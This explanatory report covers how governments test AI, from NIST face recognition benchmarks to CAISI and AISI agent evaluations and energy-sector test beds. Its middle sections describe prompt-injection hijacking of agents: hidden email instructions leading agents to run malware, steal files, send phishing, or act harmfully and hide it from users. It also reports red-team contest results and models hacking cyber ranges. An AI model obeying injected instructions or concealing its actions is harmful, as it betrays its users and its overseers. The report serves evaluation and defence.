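Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen *threshold*, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. The *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it.

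Suppose a tester tries ten pairs of each kind, and the software gives these scores out of 100:

- Same person: 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 81, 77, 72, 64, 55
- Different people: 70, 61, 52, 47, 41, 36, 30, 25, 18, 10

| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 30% |
| 60 | 10% | 20% |
| 75 | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more people who should be accepted. No threshold brings both error rates to zero here, because one pair of strangers scored 70 and two same-person pairs scored lower. *Face Recognition*, by NIST's Grother (2026), describes the threshold as the system owner's way of carrying out a policy. Apple, for example, claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID on its phones, and accepts that a phone will sometimes reject its owner.

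A developer could make either rate very low by choosing the threshold, so NIST fixes the false match rate, often at one in a million, and compares the false non-match rates.

Searching a database is harder than comparing two photographs. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing a stranger's photograph with 12 million others would produce about 12 false matches. A search needs a much stricter threshold, so NIST reports searches separately. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, the main ranking compares how often each product misses the right person when the false positive rate is three in a thousand.

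### Two decades of falling error rates

NIST found that the best software failed to find the right person in about 4% of mugshot searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. In 2023, software from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The databases and thresholds changed over the years, so these figures show only a rough trend, but the improvement is far too large for those changes to explain.

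Grother illustrates the improvement in face recognition with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave them a similarity score that 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would equal or exceed. With Idemia's 2024 algorithm, fewer than one such pair in two million would. In a 2026 demonstration, algorithms searched for Grother's 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. They ranked it first even when the search photograph was taken ten years later and showed him in full profile.

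Many algorithms now perform well, not just a few leaders. By March 2026, more than 350 had entered NIST's test of one-to-one comparison. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

In a 2018 report, NIST credited its regular, free and public tests with fostering this progress. Most of the progress probably came from deep neural networks, which transformed face recognition from about 2014. But the tests quickly showed buyers and rivals whose software had improved, which must have added to the pressure on other developers to improve theirs.

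### Differences between groups of people

An algorithm's average error rate can hide large differences between demographic groups. In December 2019, NIST published a study of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The size of this gap varied widely between algorithms. False non-match rates differed much less between groups.

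Results in Grother's 2026 talk show that the gaps persist in a more recent algorithm from the company Innovatrics. At the same threshold, and among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland but 1 in 1,550 pairs of men born in Ghana, about 15 times the rate. An owner who relied on the average rate would give the men from Ghana much weaker protection against impostors than expected. In Grother's examples of database searches, the false positive rate ranges from about 1 in 1,300 for East European men to 1 in 16 for East Asian women.

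Without the test, a buyer would struggle to find such gaps. Measuring a rate of 1 in 24,000 takes many thousands of comparisons within each group, and few buyers have enough photographs with reliable information about the people in them.

### Masks, photographs and blended faces

The accuracy tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. NIST separately tests software that detects cheating, and these tests are the part of the face programme closest to a security test.

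Grother distinguishes impostors, who want to resemble someone else, from people hiding from the police, who want to avoid a match with their own earlier photographs. Impostors can easily find most people's faces on social media or a company website, but fingerprints and irises are much harder to copy.

In 2023 NIST published results for software that tries to detect, from the image alone, attacks such as masks and photographs held up to the camera. The test covered nine kinds of attack. Some algorithms were good at detecting two or three of them, but none detected them all. A buyer therefore needs to know which attacks a product can detect, and a high rank for accuracy does not show this.

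NIST also tests the detection of *morphs*, pictures that blend two people's faces. Some countries let passport applicants send in their own photograph. An accomplice can apply with a morph, and the attacker can then travel on the accomplice's genuine passport, because the picture resembles both of them. Grother says that software examining only the picture can work well on morphs made with a program represented in its training data, but not on morphs made with new programs. Comparing the passport picture with a live photograph at the border works more generally. Filters against prompt injection can similarly work well on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but not on new ones.

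### Why the face tests work, and what they leave out

Face recognition is a narrow enough task for hundreds of products to use the same interface, and it has a right answer: two photographs either show the same person or they do not. Government records usually supply that answer, although Grother notes that some people appear in them under two identities. Most AI products are harder to mark because, for instance, two experts may disagree about whether an AI office assistant should have followed an instruction in an email.

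Buyers also seem to pay attention to the results. NIST stresses that they are not a certification, but sellers advertise them. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its latest results in August. The company reported first place in every mugshot search and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

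The tables are detailed enough for buyers to look up the kind of photograph they will use. In January 2026, an algorithm from the company Entrust ranked 178th at matching visa photographs with border photographs but 131st at matching border photographs with kiosk photographs, Biometric Update reported in *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

NIST tests the algorithm, however, while a buyer gets a whole system, and a poor camera can make a good algorithm perform badly. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score with a stranger's, so bad pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Old pictures are also a problem, especially pictures of children. In one test, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose reference photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Some owners also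 keep using old software long after better versions are available.

The operator's choices can matter even more. In many police investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the person in the search photograph is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and only a human reviewer can prevent a false accusation. Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard, particularly for reviewers who are tired, untrained or short of time. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches. A better algorithm makes such mistakes less likely, but algorithm rankings don't measure whether police look for other evidence before arresting someone.

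### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. Unlike the pilot in the TEST AI Act, it did not need a new law. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. *Data providers* contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models do on the task. *Model providers* submit a model and learn how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules may apply, but NIST will take only a few more tests and models in the first of four phases. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

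As in the face tests, NIST keeps the data secret so that developers cannot train on it. Secrecy could be harder to maintain for the best language models. A face recognition company sends NIST a copy of its software, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally offer their leading models only through their own servers. These companies would have to give NIST a copy, or NIST would have to send them the questions and trust them not to keep any.

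According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, every submitted model's results will appear online alongside the submitting organisation's name, and NIST will publish a summary report at least once a year. By mid-August 2026, *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Area | What the model has to do | Number of cases | Example model's score |
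|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Give the probabilities that a chart of electrical measurements shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 |
| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants fits an image of DNA data | 10,000 | 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three frames from a video show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | 0.07 |

The scores use different formulas, so they cannot be compared. For genomics, NIST (2026) averages the rates of two mistakes, accepting an incorrect list and rejecting a correct one. A model that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would score 0.5, and the example model did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this result with 10,000 cases, though NIST had chosen difficult parts of the genome.

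The public safety score looks much better, but it depends on how NIST weighs the mistakes. NIST (2026) gives a false alarm 20 times the weight of a missed event and assumes that events make up 1% of cases. The score is then the share of events missed plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate. In a test of 3,000 cases, one false alarm would add at least 0.66. If NIST applied the formula as published, the example model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

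These weights suit a control room that watches thousands of cameras and would be overwhelmed by false alarms. They would be much less suitable for a school with one camera, which might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a fire. The videos were also scripted, and real events may be harder to recognise. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on the present tasks may not carry over to new ones.

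AITE measures performance, not security. None of its first three tests includes an attacker, although Defense One (2026) described the programme as focused on "safety analysis". NIST does not alter the images to mislead the model, hide instructions in them or try to extract private data. Keeping the test data secret prevents developers from tuning their models to it, but the results do not show whether a model can resist an attack.

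The programme could add security tests later, because outsiders can propose tasks. A data provider could offer photographs of road signs with stickers on them, or emails containing malicious instructions. Keeping this data secret would stop developers from preparing for those particular attacks. But the attackers in the prompt injection experiments adapted to the model under test. A fixed collection cannot do that, so a security test would also need red teams or programs that search for new attacks.

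## What government testers found in commercial AI models and agents

NIST already employs people at CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, to look for new attacks on language models. They often work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years.

### What developers let the testers see

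Developers work with both institutes voluntarily. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, according to MeriTalk, later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and in classified settings. Buyers will not see the results of the classified evaluations.

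The institutes can get much more access to a model than a customer can. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given government researchers access to their models, their training data and the classifiers that screen for misuse. Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed.

Removing the safeguards makes sense when testers want to know what a model can attack, such as a company's network, because they learn little about its ability if it refuses to try. Testers should normally leave the safeguards on when they study how a model can be attacked, for example by a stranger's email that makes an office assistant act against its user, because a real attacker would have to get past them. A good result in one kind of test is weak evidence about the other, since a model that is bad at hacking may still follow malicious instructions in an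 email.

Voluntary access makes testers dependent on developers' goodwill. Testers "have to stay on their good side", said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Those complaints came from outside evaluators, and a government body probably has more bargaining power, but CAISI also depends on the companies' consent.

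### Hijacking an agent in a simulated office

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025, describes tests of *agent hijacking*, CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The tests used AgentDojo, free software from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each setting gives the agent simulated tools, such as an email account.

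In each test, the user gives the agent an ordinary task. While doing it, the agent reads an email, file or web page in which the testers have hidden instructions for a different, harmful task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's tests.

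CAISI first spent several days repairing bugs in the software and adding more serious goals for the attacker. These included making the agent download and run an unknown program, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried out each of the three.

The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting. Red teams from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that the result would not depend on knowing the exact task. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about the victim's workplace.

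The agent was the same in both measurements. A buyer who had seen only the 11% would have badly overestimated its security.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Across five of the attacker's goals, the average success rate was 57%, but the goals differed greatly in success rate and potential harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The file theft had a low success rate, but even that could matter far more to a company than a high rate for the harmless email. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous.

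### Why a single attempt understates the risk

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. When CAISI tried each attack for those five goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The formula for planting a fake road sign also applies here. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

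By the same formula, an attack that works 57% of the time would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, but CAISI measured a success rate of only 80%. This is probably because the average combines goals that the attacks almost always achieved with others that they almost never did. The following invented figures would produce both of CAISI's averages.

| Attacker's goal | Success in one attempt | Success within 25 attempts |
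|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Almost 100% |
| B | 90% | Almost 100% |
| C | 80% | Almost 100% |
| D | 20% | 99.6% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Repetition made a big difference only for goal D. It had no effect on goal E, because a model that reliably ignores a certain text will keep ignoring it.

Attempts outside the laboratory are not independent either. A company may block the sender after the first suspicious message, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, but an attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the message will do better than predicted. Testers should also report whether they changed the attack between attempts.

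### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI also worked with OpenAI to look for weaknesses in a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and built a demonstration attack that got past the product's protections about half the time, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

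Retraining a model normally takes much longer than a day, so OpenAI probably changed the software around it. Such a change, like Microsoft's fix for Copilot, does not make the model immune to hidden instructions.

AISI concentrated on attacks by users themselves. From May 2025, its red team tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave the team tools that the public does not have, and they worked in a weekly cycle so that OpenAI could improve a safeguard and have the team attack it again. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* notes that Anthropic described its own work with both institutes at the same time.

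This kind of cooperation makes products safer but does little to help buyers choose between them. To help with that choice, testers have to run the same test on several products and publish the results.

### DeepSeek and its American rivals

In autumn 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks covering security, ability and cost.

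NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. The DeepSeek models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away the user's login details.

A buyer cannot judge how dangerous an agent is from the ratio alone. An attack that works 12 times as often could succeed 6% of the time instead of 0.5%, or 96% instead of 8%. At 6%, a company might manage the risk by having employees approve important actions, but at 96%, it would be reckless to give the agent access to its email.

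The choice of models is a more serious problem. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did unusually well in a public hacking contest soon afterwards. Attacks in that contest succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's result therefore supports a conclusion about two American companies, but not about American models in general.

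CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones. The same evaluation measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views, and found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Putting political and security findings in one report makes it easier to dismiss both. But later research supports the hijacking result. *BrowseSafe++* and a team at Google DeepMind used other methods and also found DeepSeek models easy to hijack.

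### Public red-team contests

A government red team has limited people and ideas, while public contests bring in hundreds of attackers and pay those who succeed. In a contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents running on 22 different models break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Instructions hidden in material that the agents read worked much better than direct requests. When attackers tried to make agents leak confidential information, hidden instructions succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct requests 7.8%.

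The organisers then reran a selection of the attacks. With one attempt, they got the models to break between 20% and 60% of the rules tested. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

The security company Gray Swan ran another contest in late 2025. AISI and several developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped analyse the results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

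Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, a sensible precaution since some sponsors had their own models in the contest. More capable models were not reliably more secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users choose a model.

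These rates do not predict how often real attacks on agents will succeed. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. Outside attackers usually lack this information. Participants also differed in skill, and many of their attempts were early experiments.

Opus 4.5 was less safe than its 0.5% attack success rate suggests. It faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of them, or 35%. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, each scenario would have received about 324, and attackers would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in the weaker ones. The average does not show whether an owner's use of the model resembles the 13 scenarios where attacks succeeded or the 24 where they all failed.

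Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A test bed with a limited budget might therefore do best to search for attacks on the most resistant model and then try them on the rest.

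Newer models resist this kind of attack better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But in the *BrowseSafe++* tests, later models such as Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did much worse once attackers could revise their text.

Gray Swan held five more rounds of the contest between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The scenarios involve irreversible damage, such as deleted data or unwanted payments. Gray Swan has also started a contest in which people attack agents together with the software that surrounds them in real products. Buyers will probably learn more from its results than from tests of the model alone.

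### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Many of the successful attacks in a test can be near copies of each other, so a large number of them doesn't necessarily mean the test was thorough. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in automated attack tools, which developers use to collect examples for training a model to resist attacks.

The researchers ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on. The last row of the table gives the result for whichever of the three worked best.

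| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which the tool's attacks succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked test tasks after training | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps using it. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few tricks.

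With only 40 tasks, the gap between 19 and 11 could be partly luck. But Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

Their own system rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique. Attacks succeeded against models trained with it on no more than 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when attackers could rewrite their text about 250 times. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, so it had not become secure simply by refusing tasks.

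Public contests, which the study did not examine, can have the same problem. Gray Swan's contest removed only exact duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting distinct techniques, rather than successful attacks, would better show how thoroughly someone has tested a product.

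### How tests age

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated as developers train their models to resist it. Tests of what a model can attack can no longer show which model is the most dangerous once models have improved enough to all get full marks.

AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. AISI found that by May a newer version of the model had completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

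AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the earlier ranges, contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. In the first round of tests, reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

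Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run took the model 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The range was easier to break into than a well-defended company's network. No security staff were watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer ones. This security flaw in the test bed made the task easier than AISI had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and made no progress, so the newer models are clearly much better at hacking.

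Success on the Zero Energy range no longer distinguishes the strongest models. AISI can still compare them on speed and cost. For example, GPT-6 Astra's typical run cost $429, more than twice as much as its successor's. AISI could also make the range harder by adding defenders.

AISI had switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards, and nobody was trying to mislead the model, so the result does not show how easily someone could hijack it. But the Google DeepMind team found that more capable models also write better prompt injections, which can make old security results obsolete. A product that passed a security test in spring may therefore be less secure by winter, even if its developer has changed nothing.

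Replacing outdated tests is expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

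## Test beds for particular sectors: US energy, the European Union and Singapore

A red team can measure how often an AI agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, but it also needs people and equipment from the relevant industry to learn what such a mistake would do to a hospital or a power grid. Electricity is an obvious place to start. According to *TAIGR*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory (Huffman, 2025), utilities have long used statistics to plan maintenance and forecast demand, and AI can now predict outages and suggest how operators should respond. If operators followed a bad suggestion, they could destabilise the grid.

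### Mjölnir

The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) lists the intended users as utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, AI suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations".

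Users upload a model and run attacks on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder gets in. To test whether a model that forecasts electricity demand behaves incorrectly, users might slightly alter meter readings to make the forecast too low. To test how it performs during a failure, they might cut off the readings from a tenth of the meters.

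In *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning Based Power Grid Load*, Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues describe forecasting methods that are fairly accurate in normal conditions but highly vulnerable to stealthy attacks. A utility that checked only accuracy in normal conditions would miss this vulnerability.

The department promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which models are most robust and by how much. These would help a utility choose between two products, which most of the bills in Congress would not do. But the department did not name the attacks at the launch, and it gave no test results or user numbers then or when it announced an extension in July. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how demanding the tests are or whether utilities use them.

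The need to upload a model could also limit who benefits. A utility that rents a model on a vendor's servers has no copy to upload, so it would need the vendor's cooperation.

### What a leakage test measures

Models often do better on the examples they learned from than on new ones. An attacker can use this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called *membership inference*. If several utilities pool records of past break-ins to train a model that detects intruders, an attacker who confirms that a power station's record was in the pool learns that the station was broken into.

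In the simplest version, the attacker gives the model the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's answer is unusually confident. A tester can measure how well this works by trying it on records known to be in the training data (members) and records known not to be (non-members). Suppose the attack flags 60 of 100 members and wrongly flags 40 of 100 non-members. Its *advantage* is the difference between the two rates, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1.

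The advantage does not always show how much harm an attack does. The table compares this attack with a more cautious one that has the same advantage. Both attackers examine 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data.

| | First attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 60% | 20.1% |
| Non-members flagged | 40% | 0.1% |
| Advantage | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct flags | 600 | 201 |
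| False flags | 39,600 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged record is a member | 1.5% | 67% |

The first attacker has learned almost nothing about any single record, because 1% of the records were members to begin with. The cautious attacker has a list of 300 records and can be fairly confident about each one. A good leakage test therefore fixes the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and reports the share of members that the attack still finds. NIST similarly fixes the false match rate in its face recognition tests.

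Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. With only 100 non-members, an attack with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce no false alarms about nine times in ten, so the tester could not tell it from an attack that never produces them. Running a strong attack also takes computing power. A model may answer confidently because a record is easy rather than because it was trained on that record, so a skilled attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

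Membership inference requires the attacker to have a candidate record already, whereas in *data extraction* the attacker recovers the record itself. For example, language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so an attacker can make one produce a large amount of text, then use membership inference to pick out the passages it probably memorised. NIST (2025) classes both methods as privacy attacks, along with *property inference*, which reveals a fact about the training data as a whole.

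In slides on these attacks, Kegelmeyer (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, called the available defences "a distressingly shallow set of ideas". The best-founded one is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. A number called ε sets the limit. In the strictest form, the share of members an attack finds can be at most *e*^ε times its false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, but the formula allows it to find all of them if ε is 8. A vendor's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

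The noise also makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, which it has to learn from a few records. This is a serious drawback in the energy sector, where utilities want their models to recognise rare events such as blackouts and break-ins.

### Stormbreaker

Mjölnir's comparisons work best for a model with one clear job, such as forecasting. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the network it works in. In July 2026 CESER and Livermore extended the test bed to language models and agents with a second platform, Stormbreaker. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that changing only the model is a weakness of apples-to-apples tests. A model that ranks first in such a test may do badly with another utility's tools.

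Stormbreaker offers two kinds of experiment. In *configuration transfer*, the user changes one or more parts of the set-up, such as the tools or the instructions, and measures the effect. In *limit discovery*, the user makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Limit discovery should keep a test useful for longer, because two models that both pass at the starting level may fail at different points. The UK's AI Security Institute could no longer see such differences between the strongest models once they could all complete its hardest range.

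Testing many different set-ups is expensive, though. A fixed test of 5 models needs 5 set-ups, but combining those models with 4 sets of instructions, 3 sets of tools and 3 simulated networks makes 180 (5 × 4 × 3 × 3). Each set-up needs several runs because a language model's behaviour varies. A utility would learn more at lower cost by testing a few set-ups close to its own.

Stormbreaker can also show how much a model would help people defend or attack the grid, as distinct from how easily an outsider could hijack the model.

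### Dioptra, Photon and the planning grants

Several other public projects provide tools or money for test beds without being tied to one industry. NIST's Dioptra is the most developed. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* that it began as an experimental platform for comparing attacks and defences under varied conditions. NIST released version 1.0.0 as open-source software in 2024. SC Media reported that it was meant for buyers and auditors as well as developers and researchers, and that it has a web interface for people with little programming experience.

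Dioptra is modular, so a user can replace the model, the training data, the attack or the defence and keep the rest the same. If a vendor claims that a filter stops altered images, a buyer can run the same attack with and without the filter. Dioptra provides a common way to run such experiments, but users still have to choose attacks that match the threats they face.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a research centre for AI security with two tools of its own. One is Photon, which the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes as searching for weaknesses in models on a very large scale. The laboratory owns Frontier, the first supercomputer to perform a billion billion calculations a second, and can probe a model in many ways at once. That much computing power would suit the stronger kinds of membership inference, but the laboratory's description gives no findings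 from Photon.

The other tool, Lantern, lets a person adjust an attack on an image classifier and see the effect immediately. The article *Lantern* criticises the usual practice of attacking a large set of images and reporting the share that the model gets wrong. Real attackers usually do not attack in bulk, and can work on one image until the attack succeeds. The criticism is fair, but a tester comparing two models still needs a success rate. Interactive tools are better for finding a new attack, which the tester can then run on many images.

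The National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid for planning. In 2024 it invited applications for grants to prepare existing test beds for AI, so that researchers could study new systems with their intended users. One example it gave was having meteorologists assess AI weather models. The grants cover collecting preliminary data, building a team, designing the test bed, and planning its governance and management. They do not pay for a working test bed, so a successful project would need more money before anyone could test a product. The programme followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

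### The European Union's facilities

The European Union has spent far more on test beds for particular sectors. In 2023 it launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, one each for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission puts the budget at €40 million to €60 million for each and more than €220 million in total. Half comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and half from other sources, such as national governments, according to European Digital Innovation Hubs, an EU support network. The facilities have sites in 16 member states.

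Any technology provider in Europe can apply to test AI software or robots at the EU facilities. Products should be past the laboratory stage but need not be on sale yet. The facilities are subsidised because start-ups and other small firms often cannot get or afford realistic places to test, according to Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, an article on an EU discussion site. The farming facility, for example, has helped Italian firms test systems for managing vineyards and spraying crops precisely, as Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *X-TEF* (2025) reports.

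The EU's test facilities exist mainly to bring European products to market, and security is a small part of that. The health facility has 52 partners in nine countries, according to TEF-Health. Its catalogue, *Virtual services*, lists 72 services that developers can use remotely, including one that evaluates an AI system's cybersecurity. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, designs and runs the tests and writes a report. The catalogue gives data protection, access control and logins as examples of what the evaluation covers. Those are sensible priorities, since thousands of Ray servers were exposed because they didn't require a login, but a hospital would also want to know whether the model leaks patients' records.

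The facilities can help national authorities run regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A small company could then get technical evidence and legal advice at the same time, but it might be less willing to look for its worst flaws with a regulator present.

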